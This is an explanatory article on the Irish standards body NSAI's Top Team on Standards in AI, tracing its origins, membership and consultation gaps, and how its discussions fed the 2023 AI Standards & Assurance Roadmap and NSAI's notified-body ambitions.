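# NSAI's Top Team on Standards in AI and its stakeholder consultation

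## Why Ireland set up an expert group on AI standards, 2019 to 2020

The Top Team on Standards in AI was a group of Irish experts who advised the state on standards for artificial intelligence and on how to help the country develop and use it. The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), the state body for standards, certification and measurement, set up the group in 2020 at the request of the enterprise department (called "the Department" below because its name has changed several times). NSAI invited the members from companies, universities, law firms and public bodies, and they were unpaid. In July 2023 NSAI published two documents from their work. The *Paper outlining the deliberations of the Top Team on Standards in AI* (2023) briefly summarises the members' discussions. The *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023) lists ten actions for getting Ireland ready for the AI Act, the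 EU's law on AI.

### Standards and EU product law

NSAI inspects petrol pumps and taximeters, keeps the atomic clock behind Ireland's official timescale, and audits companies and certifies those that pass. It also develops and sells standards, which are documents of agreed requirements or guidance that experts write by consensus. Its best-selling standard in 2020, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2020*, was the new edition of the national wiring rules. Industry experts on an NSAI committee wrote it, the public had a chance to comment, and electricians and designers bought more than 3,500 copies that year. Standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding. By 2022, the law would require every electrical installation in Ireland to meet the wiring rules.

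Few standards originate in Ireland. NSAI published 1,349 standards in 2020 and counted eight of them as new Irish creations. International standards come mainly from ISO and IEC, and European ones from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. NSAI belongs to all five bodies and runs mirror committees to have a say in what they write. Each mirror committee is a group of Irish experts that follows one international or European committee, comments on its drafts and decides how Ireland will vote.

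EU product law relies heavily on this system. For many kinds of product, the legislation contains only general "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is one that the European bodies write at the European Commission's request to accompany a particular law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat the product as meeting the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. The manufacturer can sometimes carry it out alone, but riskier products need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the job.

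AI software that picks out possible tumours on hospital scans is a medical device, so the EU's Medical Devices Regulation applies to it. The company that makes it must, among other things, keep the product's risks under control, and can use ISO 14971, a standard on risk management for medical devices, to do so. The company cannot sell the software in the EU until a notified body has examined the product and the company's procedures and issued a certificate. In Ireland that body could well be NSAI, which was designated under the new regulation in February 2020 after two and a half years of preparation, and was then the only Irish notified body in medical technology. NSAI later pointed out that this role already obliges it to assess AI when the AI is a component of a medical device.

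Testing, audit and certification are forms of assurance, which means evaluating an AI system and showing others that it meets requirements. In early 2020 they applied to AI only as part of other products. The European Commission published a white paper on AI that February but did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. A group on AI standards that started work in 2020 therefore had no AI law to tie its advice to.

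### A tool of jobs policy

The idea of a "Top Team" came from *Future Jobs Ireland 2019* (March 2019), a government plan from the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, and at first had nothing to do with standards. Ireland was then close to full employment, with unemployment at 5.7% at the end of 2018, but ministers worried that threats such as Brexit and automation might change that. The Department was also uneasy that productivity had been falling in small Irish firms while the economy relied on a few large multinationals.

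Top Teams were meant for promising sectors where no single organisation could remove the obstacles to growth. Each team would have specific terms of reference, a task-based agenda and a limited lifespan. The Department envisaged a small core of major stakeholders, including a senior business development manager. It wanted each team to cover a whole sector so that multinationals and small Irish firms would work together. It planned to run only a few teams at a time and to avoid duplicating groups that already worked well.

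The plan's three pilots for 2019 were AI, offshore renewable energy, and GovTech, the use of digital technology in public services. The Department wanted the AI team to raise Ireland's capability in developing AI and to help companies use AI in their products and services. That description did not mention standards, which came up under a separate ambition in the plan. There, the Department suggested that NSAI could act as a bridge between standards and Irish business, and promised to bring international standards meetings to Ireland.

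In July 2019 the government gave the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, a timetable for the pilots. The AI team was due in the last quarter of 2019. The Department would lead it, with other departments and agencies as stakeholders. The public expenditure department was in charge of GovTech, and the climate department was in charge of offshore renewables. Membership would probably include industry and the research community as well as the state.

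The pilots were among 127 deliverables for 2019, but on 20 November the minister told the Oireachtas (2019) only that "we are establishing" the three teams. *Future Jobs Ireland*, a progress update from the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation from around the same time, still listed all three as on track for that year. The government did not appoint NSAI's standards division to lead a Top Team on AI standards until January 2020, according to NSAI's annual report. NSAI's 2023 papers give only the year and describe a request from the Department, using a name the Department took later in 2020.

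The delay was short, only a few weeks from the end of 2019 to the appointment. The larger changes were that NSAI now ran the team in place of its parent department, and that the team's subject had narrowed from AI to standards in AI. NSAI's accounts of the group's origin don't explain either change. The Department may plausibly have merged two parts of its own plan, the AI pilot and the ambition to make Ireland a leader in standards, and given both to NSAI because it already worked on standards. The team kept part of its original, broader remit, since its members also went on to discuss skills, infrastructure and the adoption of AI.

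The pandemic arrived two months later. The government had NSAI work on guides for reopening shops and a specification for face masks. In September 2020 the new enterprise minister, Leo Varadkar, wrote in the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) that Future Jobs Ireland would need to be reconsidered in light of COVID-19. NSAI nevertheless finished terms of reference for the Top Team. In August 2020 it completed an interim report on European and Irish policy priorities and Ireland's role in standardisation, to guide the members' discussions.

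### Why NSAI was a plausible host

NSAI was the natural choice for work on AI standards. Since 2018 it had run the Irish mirror committee for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. By 2020 the mirror committee had 30 members, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2020* for its ICT standards committee, and was the second largest of the 16 ICT subcommittees, after the one on blockchain. Its chair, David Filip of the ADAPT research centre at Trinity College Dublin, also led SC 42's working group on the trustworthiness of AI, and NSAI provided that group's secretariat. The working group had received eight projects, on subjects such as bias, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. In 2020 Irish experts also took part in five meetings of the focus group on AI run by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

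In April 2019, a month after the government launched Future Jobs Ireland, NSAI and the ADAPT centre hosted SC 42's third plenary in Dublin, the committee's first in Europe. The hosts expected more than 150 experts from 22 countries, including some from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Huawei. The Irish Computer Society, which had a seat on the Top Team, later linked NSAI's leadership to this international work in TechCentral.ie's *Ireland’s AI Top Team to boost AI standards development* (2021).

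The trustworthiness group did not publish its first document until 2020. It was a technical report, which gave an overview of the subject but set no requirements that a product could be certified against. A year later, NSAI (2021) counted seven publications from SC 42 in total, five of them on big data. NSAI was keen enough on this work to adopt the committee's documents directly as Irish standards, instead of waiting for European versions as it usually did.

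NSAI also had a stake in the answer, because it sells standards and certificates and an organisation that does so will tend to see a use for both. Its expertise comes largely from outside volunteers, many of whom work for the firms that standards affect. The chair of its ICT standards committee, Terry Landers, was Microsoft's chief standards officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and had served three terms on NSAI's board by the time he left the board in 2020. Standards bodies everywhere depend on industry experts, and it is hard to see who else could supply the knowledge. Still, when a department asks its standards agency what the country should do about AI, the answer is more likely to favour standards.

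### The 2019 survey

NSAI had limited evidence that businesses wanted AI standards. For the opening of the Dublin meeting, it commissioned the polling firm Opinions.ie to survey just over 100 IT, business and technology professionals at large and small companies. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Four in ten Irish companies currently use Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reported that almost four in ten companies were using AI and more than half planned to use it within five years. About 82% of respondents said the development of AI standards was important to their business.

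If exactly 100 people had answered and the pollster had drawn them at random, the usual 95% margin of error on the first figure would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true share of AI users could be between roughly 30% and 50%. The margin on the 82% figure would be seven or eight points.

The choice of respondents is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. People who work in IT and technology are more likely than most to have an employer that uses AI, and a survey of professionals differs from a survey of companies, in which each firm counts once. A sample like this cannot support the headline about "Irish companies". The figure on standards is more reliable if it is read as describing people in or near the technology business, since a clear majority of them liked the idea even with a generous allowance for error. But respondents could call standards important without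 committing to anything. The published results do not cover which standards they wanted, or whether their employers would pay for them or send staff to help write them.

The survey cannot have prompted the AI pilot either, because the government had announced the pilot a month earlier. At most, the survey strengthened NSAI's case for a leading role in the pilot.

### Which came first, the group or the strategy

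NSAI's web page about the group, *Top Teams for Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the Top Team's pilot to Future Jobs Ireland in 2019. The sentence before that describes the team as established "as part of" Ireland's National AI Strategy, *AI - Here for Good*, and NSAI (2021) again called the team part of the strategy in an October 2021 news item. NSAI has thus done much to spread the common account that the team began under the strategy.

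The government's AI strategy could not have led to NSAI's appointment, because the government published it in July 2021, some eighteen months after appointing NSAI and almost a year after NSAI had finished the interim report. The wording of NSAI's annual report for 2020 also suggests a link to Future Jobs Ireland. The report gave the team's purpose as realising opportunities from new technology "and the move to a low carbon economy", an odd aim for a group on AI standards. The phrase comes almost word for word from the heading under which Future Jobs Ireland introduced all three pilots, one of which was about offshore wind and other marine energy.

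The group is easily mistaken for a product of the national AI strategy because the government planned the two together. In March 2019 the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation promised both an AI strategy and an AI Top Team within the year, and said the team would help carry out the strategy. The strategy was published much later than the team was formed, and it gave the existing group the further task of publishing a roadmap on AI standards and assurance. The University of Birmingham's *Top Team on Standards in AI*, a short entry in its record of staff activities, gives the events in that order. When ministers launched the Roadmap in 2023, the Government of Ireland's *Ministers Richmond and Calleary launch Ireland’s AI Standards and Assurance Roadmap* correctly presented it as a key deliverable of the strategy, but the group itself existed before the strategy was published.

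The two 2023 documents have different origins. NSAI describes the deliberations paper in nearly the same terms the Department used for the AI pilot in 2019: more capability in developing AI, and help for companies that want to use it. The Roadmap came from the narrower 2021 request.

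## Who took part and how they were consulted, 2020 to 2021

NSAI had the terms of reference and the interim report ready in 2020. The only plenary meeting for which it has given a date took place in May 2021, nine months after the interim report. Jean Carberry, the Department's assistant secretary for the EU, digital and access, opened the meeting. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act a month earlier, so the interim report could not have covered the proposal and was already out of date on EU law when the members met.

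### Plenaries and working groups

The Top Team held two plenary meetings, and its members met in four working groups: one each for small firms and start-ups, multinationals, research, and legal and societal questions. Each group held several sessions despite the Covid restrictions, according to NSAI, and then sent a summary to NSAI's organising team, which merged the four summaries into the two documents of July 2023.

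NSAI does not give the date of the second plenary or the number of working group sessions. An entry in the University of Birmingham's staff records dates the work to 2021 and 2022, so some of it probably continued after the government published the National AI Strategy in July 2021.

Nine NSAI employees supported the process. Two looked after the multinationals and one looked after each of the other three groups. The remaining four were a project manager, a project coordinator, and one person each for business support and "compilation". The members did not write the final text themselves. NSAI says its own team used "an iterative approach to hone contributions" into a concise paper. That is a normal way to turn many meetings into 16 pages, but it left NSAI to decide which points to keep and how to word them.

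Outsiders have little to check those decisions against. NSAI's web page on the group offers both 2023 documents for download, but not the terms of reference, the interim report or the four summaries. The deliberations paper cites the terms of reference and the interim report without links, although it links to nearly everything else in its bibliography. It arranges the discussion under the headings of the National AI Strategy instead of by working group, so a reader can't tell which group raised a point, or whether the small firms and the multinationals ever disagreed.

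### The 53 participants

An annex to the deliberations paper names 53 participants and their organisations, and lists the nine NSAI support staff separately. The table groups the participants by the organisation next to their name and counts each person once.

| Type of organisation | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22 | Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Stripe, Soapbox Labs |
| Universities and research centres | 21 | University College Cork, Dublin City University, ADAPT, CeADAR |
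| State bodies | 7 | IDA Ireland, Enterprise Ireland, the medicines regulator, the consumer regulator |
| Others | 3 | The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Irish Computer Society, the Guinness Enterprise Centre |

A few of the 53 names could go in a different row. Irish Manufacturing Research is counted as a research centre and Trilateral Research as a company, though both do research for clients. Skillnet, which supports training for businesses, is counted as a state body. David Filip appears in the annex under Huawei, but he was at the ADAPT research centre when he became a leading figure in AI standards. Moving him would put the universities one ahead of the companies. None of these choices changes the picture much, as companies and researchers together make up 43 of the 53 names (about 81%).

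About 15 of the 22 company participants worked for multinationals or other large firms, with two each from IBM and Huawei. The other seven came from smaller businesses such as Soapbox Labs, which makes speech recognition for children, and Webio, which makes customer service chatbots. The split is uneven for a country whose government worried about relying on a few multinationals, but seven is a fair number for unpaid work. The annex doesn't assign people to working groups, so the small firms' group may also have included people from elsewhere, such as the Guinness Enterprise Centre, which houses start-ups.

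Most of the state's seats went to bodies that help business. IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign investment, had two people. Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish companies, and Skillnet had one each. The regulators were the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC). The Data Protection Commission, which enforces EU privacy law in Ireland, is not on the list, even though AI systems often process personal data.

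The seventh state participant was David Burke of NSAI's medical device certification business. This made NSAI the host, the editor and a participant, and Burke's part of the organisation earns money from certification. His experience was relevant, because few people in Ireland had assessed products containing AI against legal requirements. But his presence is another reason to keep NSAI's stake in mind when reading what the group said about certification.

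Some members had already worked together on AI standards. Before the international committee on AI met in Dublin in April 2019, Silicon Republic's *AI is now used by four out of 10 Irish companies* named four significant Irish contributors to the committee's work: Filip, Terry Landers of NSAI's ICT standards committee, Ray Walshe of Dublin City University, and Brian McAuliffe of HP. Filip, Landers and Walshe later joined the Top Team. Barry Smith, the NSAI employee who provided the secretariat in Dublin, was one of the two people who looked after the multinationals' group. NSAI appears to have started with people it knew and added others who worked on AI but not necessarily on standards.

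### Whether civil society had a seat

NSAI describes the Top Team as reflecting stakeholders "across industry, academia, civil society, the private and public sectors". The University of Birmingham entry uses nearly the same words, so it does not independently support the claim. A TechCentral.ie article about the Irish Computer Society's role described the team as bringing together multinationals, small firms, academia and government agencies, but did not mention civil society.

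The term usually refers to organisations independent of both the state and business, such as trade unions, charities and campaign groups. By that definition the annex does not support NSAI's claim. It lists no trade union, consumer association, human rights group, or organisation for patients or disabled people.

Civil society had at most one of the 53 seats, and only under definitions that include professional bodies. That seat was the Irish Computer Society's. The society is independent of the state, but it represents people who work in IT, and the Top Team was to take its advice on their skills and professional ethics. The CCPC also comes close because it protects consumers, but it is a state regulator and also has a duty to promote competition.

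The legal and societal working group might have made up for this, and some of its members may well have raised concerns about rights or fairness. But NSAI's web page calls it the group on "legal affairs", and the paper shortens its name to "Legal WG". Without a public summary from the group, it is hard to know how much time it spent on the societal half of its remit.

NSAI publishes only the names of those who took part. It may have invited a union or a rights group that declined, in which case the absence of such groups would be weaker evidence about NSAI's choices.

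### The public consultation of 2019

The Top Team's work, which NSAI calls a "consultative process", was by invitation from NSAI and was not a public consultation. Neither the deliberations paper nor the web page mentions an open call for submissions or a draft of the Roadmap for outsiders to comment on.

Before the Top Team existed, the Department held a public consultation on the National AI Strategy. According to a July reply to the Oireachtas (2019), the Department first met its own agencies on 22 May 2019 and other government departments on 17 June, and planned to speak to industry bodies and academics next. It then opened an online questionnaire to everyone from 16 October to 7 November.

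The questionnaire drew 85 responses. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation also received seven written submissions, listed in its *Public consultation on the Development of a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five were from Microsoft and four business groups: the American Chamber of Commerce, Chambers Ireland, Ibec and Technology Ireland. The other two were from the CCPC and the Law Society. Anyone could make a written submission, but none of the seven came from a union or rights group.

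The consultation could reveal little about demand for AI standards. The form listed 13 issues, plus "other", and asked respondents to tick those the strategy should address. Standards shared a box with governance and regulation, so a person who ticked it might have wanted a new law and had no interest in standards. Another question asked how far respondents agreed with statements such as "I am worried about AI" and "AI will be beneficial".

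The written submissions were more informative. In *Development of a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the CCPC left the standards box empty, explaining that it had chosen the issues closest to its legal remit. It warned that online shops could use algorithms to steer consumers towards more profitable products or to quote different people different prices. It also feared that competing firms' algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any human agreement. Because investigators may struggle to understand such software, the CCPC wanted the strategy to emphasise traceability, auditability and transparent communication as part of the ethics that should underpin AI standards. Much of the rest was about small firms' access to data.

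Ibec, the main employers' group, was keener on standards. Its *Smarter Technology, Smarter Ireland* (2019) asked for a strategy in line with "globally relevant standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". It also asked for data-sharing standards and suggested testing them in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Ibec opposed a single set of rules for all AI and argued for regulation proportionate to risk.

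Ibec also proposed a permanent platform for government, enterprise and academia, for example an expert advisory forum drawn from different sectors. The Top Team was similar, although it was temporary. Nothing in NSAI's account suggests that it copied Ibec, and the government had announced the Top Teams eight months before Ibec wrote, but the main business lobby evidently had no objection to a forum of this kind. Ibec also suggested enlisting non-governmental organisations in public engagement to strengthen trust in AI, which would have given them a part in explaining AI to the public rather than a say in how the state governs it.

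It is unclear whether the responses reached the Top Team. The deliberations paper does not list the consultation among the 29 items in its bibliography. The consultation may have influenced the members indirectly, since the paper follows the structure of the strategy that the consultation was meant to inform.

### An expert group or an open one

NSAI had good reasons to rely on experts. Part of the Top Team's job was to identify existing and upcoming AI standards, and in 2021 few people outside standards committees, universities and technology firms could have helped with that. Its members also worked unpaid during a pandemic, and a larger group would have been harder to organise. The Top Team could only advise, so ministers remained free to consult others.

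The practical reasons are weaker than they look, however. Although the work was unpaid, an employee of Microsoft or Citi could probably attend as part of a salaried job, while a small charity would have had to take someone off other work. Relying on volunteers favours organisations that can spare staff. Covid may explain why the process was slow, but not why NSAI kept it closed. The Department had gathered 85 responses through an online form a few months before the pandemic, and NSAI could have done the same during it.

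The best argument for wider membership is that some questions about AI standards are not technical. Engineers can measure how often software that ranks job applicants rejects qualified women compared with qualified men, but deciding how large a gap is acceptable, and whether rejected applicants should get an explanation, is partly a question of fairness. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classed such software as high-risk. The Top Team included someone from iCIMS, which sells recruitment software, but nobody from an organisation representing workers or job applicants. iCIMS could give honest advice and still see the subject mainly from a seller's point of view.

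In 2024 the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment asked the public how Ireland should implement the AI Act, and the responses suggest that other groups had views to contribute. The 62 respondents in the Department's *Public consultation on AI Act submissions received* (2024) included the trade union SIPTU, the Irish Congress of Trade Unions and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The submission from University College Dublin's Centre for Digital Policy, *DETE consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued for involving many kinds of stakeholder and giving priority to sustainability and to labour perspectives on work.

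This comparison is somewhat unfair to NSAI. By 2024 the EU had adopted the AI Act and ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic, so unions had far more reason to respond than in 2021. None of them had sent the Department a written submission in 2019. An open call for comments on a standards roadmap might well have attracted the same companies and universities that NSAI invited.

Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the government on economic and social policy, offers another model for bringing such interests together. NESC says it reserves three seats each for nominees of business, farming, trade unions, community and voluntary organisations, and environmental organisations. Its April 2026 report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society*, describes growing recognition that the governance of AI is "a core public policy concern rather than a niche regulatory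 issue". A temporary group on standards did not need NESC's elaborate balance of interests, and copying it would have left fewer seats for people who knew the subject.

NSAI could more simply have kept its 53 experts and published a draft of the Roadmap for comment, much as it had let the public comment on the national wiring rules. This would have added a few weeks to a process that took more than three years, and it would have given the groups missing from the annex a chance to respond before NSAI settled the text. The Roadmap called for wider participation in standards work.

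## From the group's discussions to the roadmap, 2021 to 2023

On 8 July 2021 the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, and a junior minister, Robert Troy, launched the National AI Strategy. Its governance strand gave the Top Team, until then an advisory group, the task of producing "a Standards and Assurance Roadmap for AI". Digital Watch's *Ireland launches national AI strategy* noted that the government also planned to investigate regulatory sandboxes as a separate measure.

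A month later, *The National AI Strategy in a European Context* (Lewis, 2021), from parliament's research service, compared the strategy with the EU's own plan for AI and scored it from 1 to 5 in 17 areas. Trust in AI got a 4, and Lewis cited the roadmap as one reason. A 5 required new funded actions, while a 4 meant actions within existing national initiatives, which suggests that NSAI would have to write the roadmap without new money. The Top Team's list of participants includes a David Lewis of the ADAPT research centre. He is probably the same person, in which case he was partly scoring a task that his own group had just been given.

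### How NSAI turned four summaries into two documents

NSAI's staff combined the working groups' summaries, a process it calls "merge and alignment". Most of the material on standards and certification went into the Roadmap, and the rest, from tax reliefs to university courses, went into the deliberations paper.

In March 2023, twenty months after the strategy came out, a minister told the Oireachtas that NSAI was still developing the roadmap. In the deliberations paper, NSAI gives the members' views on an EU proposal of September 2022 and describes their discussions as aligned with a government White Paper of December 2022, both well after the May 2021 plenary. Some of the working groups may still have been meeting by then. NSAI's staff may also have updated the members' comments themselves for publication in 2023, which would make it harder to know what the members originally said.

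Much of the paper reads like a commentary on government policy. It reports that the members "welcomed" developments in AI policy and that their discussions "cohered with" existing skills initiatives. Its headings come from a strategy the government published two months after the plenary, but none of them covers the strands on AI and society or on public services. The paper gives the risk to existing jobs half a sentence in the background chapter, alongside a prediction of new jobs and higher incomes.

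Official accounts differ on who wrote the Roadmap. At the launch, Dara Calleary, the minister responsible for digital policy, said that NSAI had developed it, and he welcomed the Top Team's "participation and input". A few weeks later, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *AI – Here for Good* progress report, which has an introduction by Calleary, credited the Top Team instead. Calleary's statement at the launch fits the Roadmap better. In the Roadmap, NSAI describes the document as "building from" the Top Team process and names one of its own employees as "Report Editor".

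### What the members discussed

The account of the discussions is only five pages long and covers four themes: policy and regulation, skills and research, AI in Irish business, and testing and data. Surprisingly little of it is about standards. The word "certification" appears only in the annex, in the name of a participant's employer.

On policy, the members worried that small firms would struggle with the AI Act. They wanted free guidance and practical tools to explain which systems the Act covered, who was responsible for what, and how to work out a product's risk category. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, would first need to learn that the draft Act classed its product as high-risk.

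The members also favoured a single national focal point for AI, or "one-stop-shop", to advance the government's plans. NSAI attributes this idea to lessons from other countries but does not name the countries. It also does not explain how the focal point would relate to the regulators that the AI Act would require.

The members also saw value in clear complaint procedures and routes to redress for people harmed by AI. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help such people obtain evidence and claim compensation. The members thought clear routes could help organisations learn from one another's incidents and stop the same harm from continuing. This is the paper's most direct point on behalf of people affected by AI, although the first benefit it lists is less pressure on the "responsible parties".

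The members wanted more courses for specialists such as data scientists. They also wanted people who could combine AI with standards, law or ethics. For example, a company preparing for the AI Act would need someone who could read a legal requirement and tell the engineers what to test. The members supported research on specifically Irish needs, including research on AI standards and assurance.

Only one in 12 Irish enterprises used AI in 2021, according to official statistics quoted in the paper. That figure is a much better guide to ordinary firms than the headline figure from NSAI's 2019 survey, and it helps explain why the members thought many small companies needed advice on what AI could do for them.

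They expected much of that advice to come from CeADAR, a centre for applied AI at University College Dublin and the country's designated AI hub. The members wanted CeADAR to have the money, remit and profile to train companies, assess how ready they were for AI, and refer them to lawyers. They also wanted it to help firms turn working prototypes into finished products. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment put the hub's funding at €1.9 million a year. CeADAR had two people on the Top Team, so it had a stake in the advice, as NSAI did.

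The members wanted start-ups, small firms, multinationals and public bodies to have fair access to regulatory sandboxes for testing AI. They suggested adding AI to sandboxes for particular sectors, such as financial technology, and NSAI noted that Ireland could learn from a pilot Spain was running with the Commission. They also wanted Irish organisations to take data governance, which means controlling where data comes from, how good it is and who may use it, more seriously. AI systems that learn from poor data tend to make poor decisions. The members also thought the state could open up more of its own data.

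### The ten actions

The Roadmap is longer, at 28 pages, but much of it explains AI law and standards to newcomers. The version here condenses NSAI's three-page table of the ten actions.

| No. | Action | Type | Lead | Performance indicator | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a guide that matches standards to parts of the AI Act | Standards | NSAI | Publication of the guide | Early 2024, if key European standards were ready |
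| 2 | Run an awareness campaign and expand a catalogue of use cases | Both | NSAI | Sales of AI standards; publication of the catalogue; share of high-risk systems assessed by an Irish notified body | Ongoing |
| 3 | Prepare to seek designation as an AI notified body and to roll out certification schemes | Assurance | NSAI | A national scheme in place | Before the AI Act applied, projected for 2025 |
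| 4 | Write guidance on AI certification | Assurance | NSAI | Publication of the guidance | As for action 3 |
| 5 | Maximise Irish participation and influence in AI standards work | Standards | NSAI | Extent of Irish engagement | Ongoing |
| 6 | Build a diverse membership for the Irish mirror committee on AI | Standards | NSAI and the Department | A diverse and inclusive membership | Ongoing |
| 7 | Set up the national system for AI assurance, with early designation of regulators | Assurance | The Department, the future AI authority, NSAI and other authorities | Publication of the national structures and processes | As for action 3 |
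| 8 | Investigate funding, such as travel costs, for experts from small organisations, research and civil society | Standards | NSAI and the Department | Number of such experts representing Ireland | Ongoing |
| 9 | Link AI standards more closely with Irish research | Standards | NSAI and the Department | Value and share of research proposals that involve AI standards | Ongoing |
| 10 | Develop a tool that helps companies work out a system's risk category | Both | The future AI authority | Publication of the tool | Before the AI Act applied |

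NSAI gave itself sole responsibility for five actions and shared responsibility for four more. It left the risk assessment tool entirely to an authority that did not exist yet. Four deadlines depended on a law that the EU had not yet adopted, and five actions had no end date. None of the indicators had a target. NSAI could hardly fail at action 5, for example, because the only indicator was the "extent of engagement" by Irish experts, with no minimum set.

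The indicators for action 2 are the strangest. Sales of AI standards are at least as good a measure of NSAI's income as of public awareness. The share of high-risk systems that an Irish notified body had assessed would depend on how many companies chose that body, so it would be a poor measure of whether Irish businesses understood the rules.

Action 1 was more useful. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on subjects such as human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity. The international committee SC 42 already had dozens of documents published or in progress. A firm that had to keep records of what its AI system did would have had trouble finding the relevant standard among them, and a guide organised by the Act's requirements could have helped it find the right one. But NSAI could not finish such a guide until the European standards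 existed, so it made the deadline conditional.

Actions 6 and 8 dealt with who writes the standards. NSAI wanted the mirror committee to include more small firms, ethical and legal experts, and members of the public. Action 8 concerned funding, because a charity or a start-up may be unable to pay for someone to attend meetings abroad. Funding would have helped the kinds of organisation that were scarce or absent on the Top Team, but NSAI promised only to "investigate" it with the Department.

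### What carried over and what did not

The two documents match most closely on guidance. The members asked for help with the AI Act, including its risk categories, and actions 1, 4 and 10 would have provided some. The members wanted guidance to be free, but the Roadmap does not mention the price of the guides. Even a free guide to standards would refer readers to documents that NSAI sells.

Other points carried over into the roadmap in a narrower form. The members wanted to publicise Irish success stories in AI to attract investment and build trust, but the catalogue of use cases in action 2 was meant to show the benefits of standards. They had many hopes for research, and action 9 took up only those about standards. Their interest in mixed skills became a line in action 7 about building expertise in regulation and conformity assessment. A narrower focus is to be expected when a group with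 a broad remit has to produce a roadmap on standards.

Wider participation is harder to trace to the group's discussions. Actions 5, 6 and 8 all aim to get more Irish people into standards work, but the deliberations paper hardly mentions standards committees. Its closest remark is a general hope that Ireland will influence the EU's rules on AI. NSAI credits the Top Team with suggestions for strengthening Ireland's leadership in AI standards, so the members may have discussed participation and NSAI may have saved those comments for the Roadmap.

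Several of the members' points led to no action. The Roadmap gave CeADAR no task and proposed no single focal point. Data governance appears only in its lists of standards. Its actions also leave out regulatory sandboxes, because the strategy already covered them separately. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment reported in August 2023 that NSAI was following the EU pilot as part of the strategy's work on sandboxes. A year later, the department's *National AI Strategy Refresh 2024* included plans for an AI sandbox.

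None of the strategy's eight actions on governance dealt with complaints from people harmed by AI, though one was to consider AI in a review of equality law. The proposed AI Liability Directive had led the members to think about injured people, but the Roadmap's action 3 cites it as one of the reasons why Ireland will need a scheme to certify companies. Complaints and compensation are arguably matters for legislators and courts, not a standards body. The Roadmap could still have assigned them to the Department, as it assigned the risk tool to a future authority.

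An idea's appearance in both documents does not prove that it came from the Top Team. The AI Act would oblige Ireland to designate regulators regardless of the members' views, so any roadmap would probably have included action 7. The draft Act also required help for small firms, and the 2021 strategy had already promised toolkits to help them assess their AI systems. NSAI could have written most of the guidance actions from those two texts. An idea's absence from the deliberations paper is only weak evidence that the Top Team did not propose it, because NSAI edited both documents and could put each point in either one. The unpublished working-group summaries would help considerably in establishing who proposed what.

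### The plan for an Irish AI notified body

The missing summaries matter most for action 3, in which NSAI announced that it was starting preparations to seek designation as an AI notified body. The deliberations paper never mentions notified bodies. The members may have discussed the idea, which David Burke of NSAI's medical device certification business would have been well placed to raise, but it could equally have come from NSAI's management. In the foreword, NSAI's chief executive, Geraldine Larkin, presented the assurance actions as a way to meet a goal in NSAI's own strategic plan for 2022 to 2026.

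NSAI said that assessing high-risk AI would fit its existing work because it was already a notified body for medical devices, measuring instruments and construction products, and had long experience of certification. Larkin added that a national notified body was "strategically important for Ireland, and a vital support for Irish businesses".

The argument from experience is good. Few other Irish organisations could have taken on the job. NSAI knew from its work on medical devices how long a designation takes to prepare, so it was prudent to start before the AI Act had passed.

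The case for a national body is weaker. A notified body in one EU country can serve companies in all the others, so an Irish firm could get its certificate in Germany or the Netherlands. A local body would still be convenient, especially for a small company facing its first assessment. But demand was likely to be smaller than Larkin implied in the foreword, which said that high-risk AI systems would demonstrate conformity through notified bodies. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants, would have assessed the systems themselves. The main exception was remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. NSAI's existing role covered AI inside medical devices. The Roadmap contains no estimate of how many Irish companies would need the new service.

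Voluntary certification may have been the larger opportunity. SC 42 was close to finishing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The project editor was a member of NSAI's mirror committee. NSAI expected the standard to become the basis for conformity assessment. Any company that used AI could seek certification to the standard, whatever its product's risk category. However, the certificate would cover the company's management procedures and would not show that a particular product complied with the AI Act.

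NSAI therefore wrote a plan that gave itself new functions, with potential income from both kinds of certificate. It was open about this and gave its reasons. It could not designate itself, because the draft Act left designation to a national authority that had to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it designated. But NSAI was one of the leads on action 7, which called for regulators to be in place early, partly so that prospective notified bodies could apply as soon as possible. An independent estimate of demand would have made its case for the new functions more convincing.

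### The launch and its reception

Calleary and Neale Richmond, the minister for business, launched the Roadmap on 18 July 2023. Richmond said it would play "a major role in Ireland's aim of being a world leader in AI", though it mostly promised guidance and meetings. NSAI's launch statement repeated that civil society had taken part in the Top Team. Calleary, quoted in the same statement, thanked members from "academia, industry and regulators", which described the actual membership more accurately.

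The deliberations paper is dated the same month, but the statement does not mention it. In August the Department still wrote that the Top Team "will publish its report in 2023", so either the paper came out later than its cover date or the Department had not noticed it.

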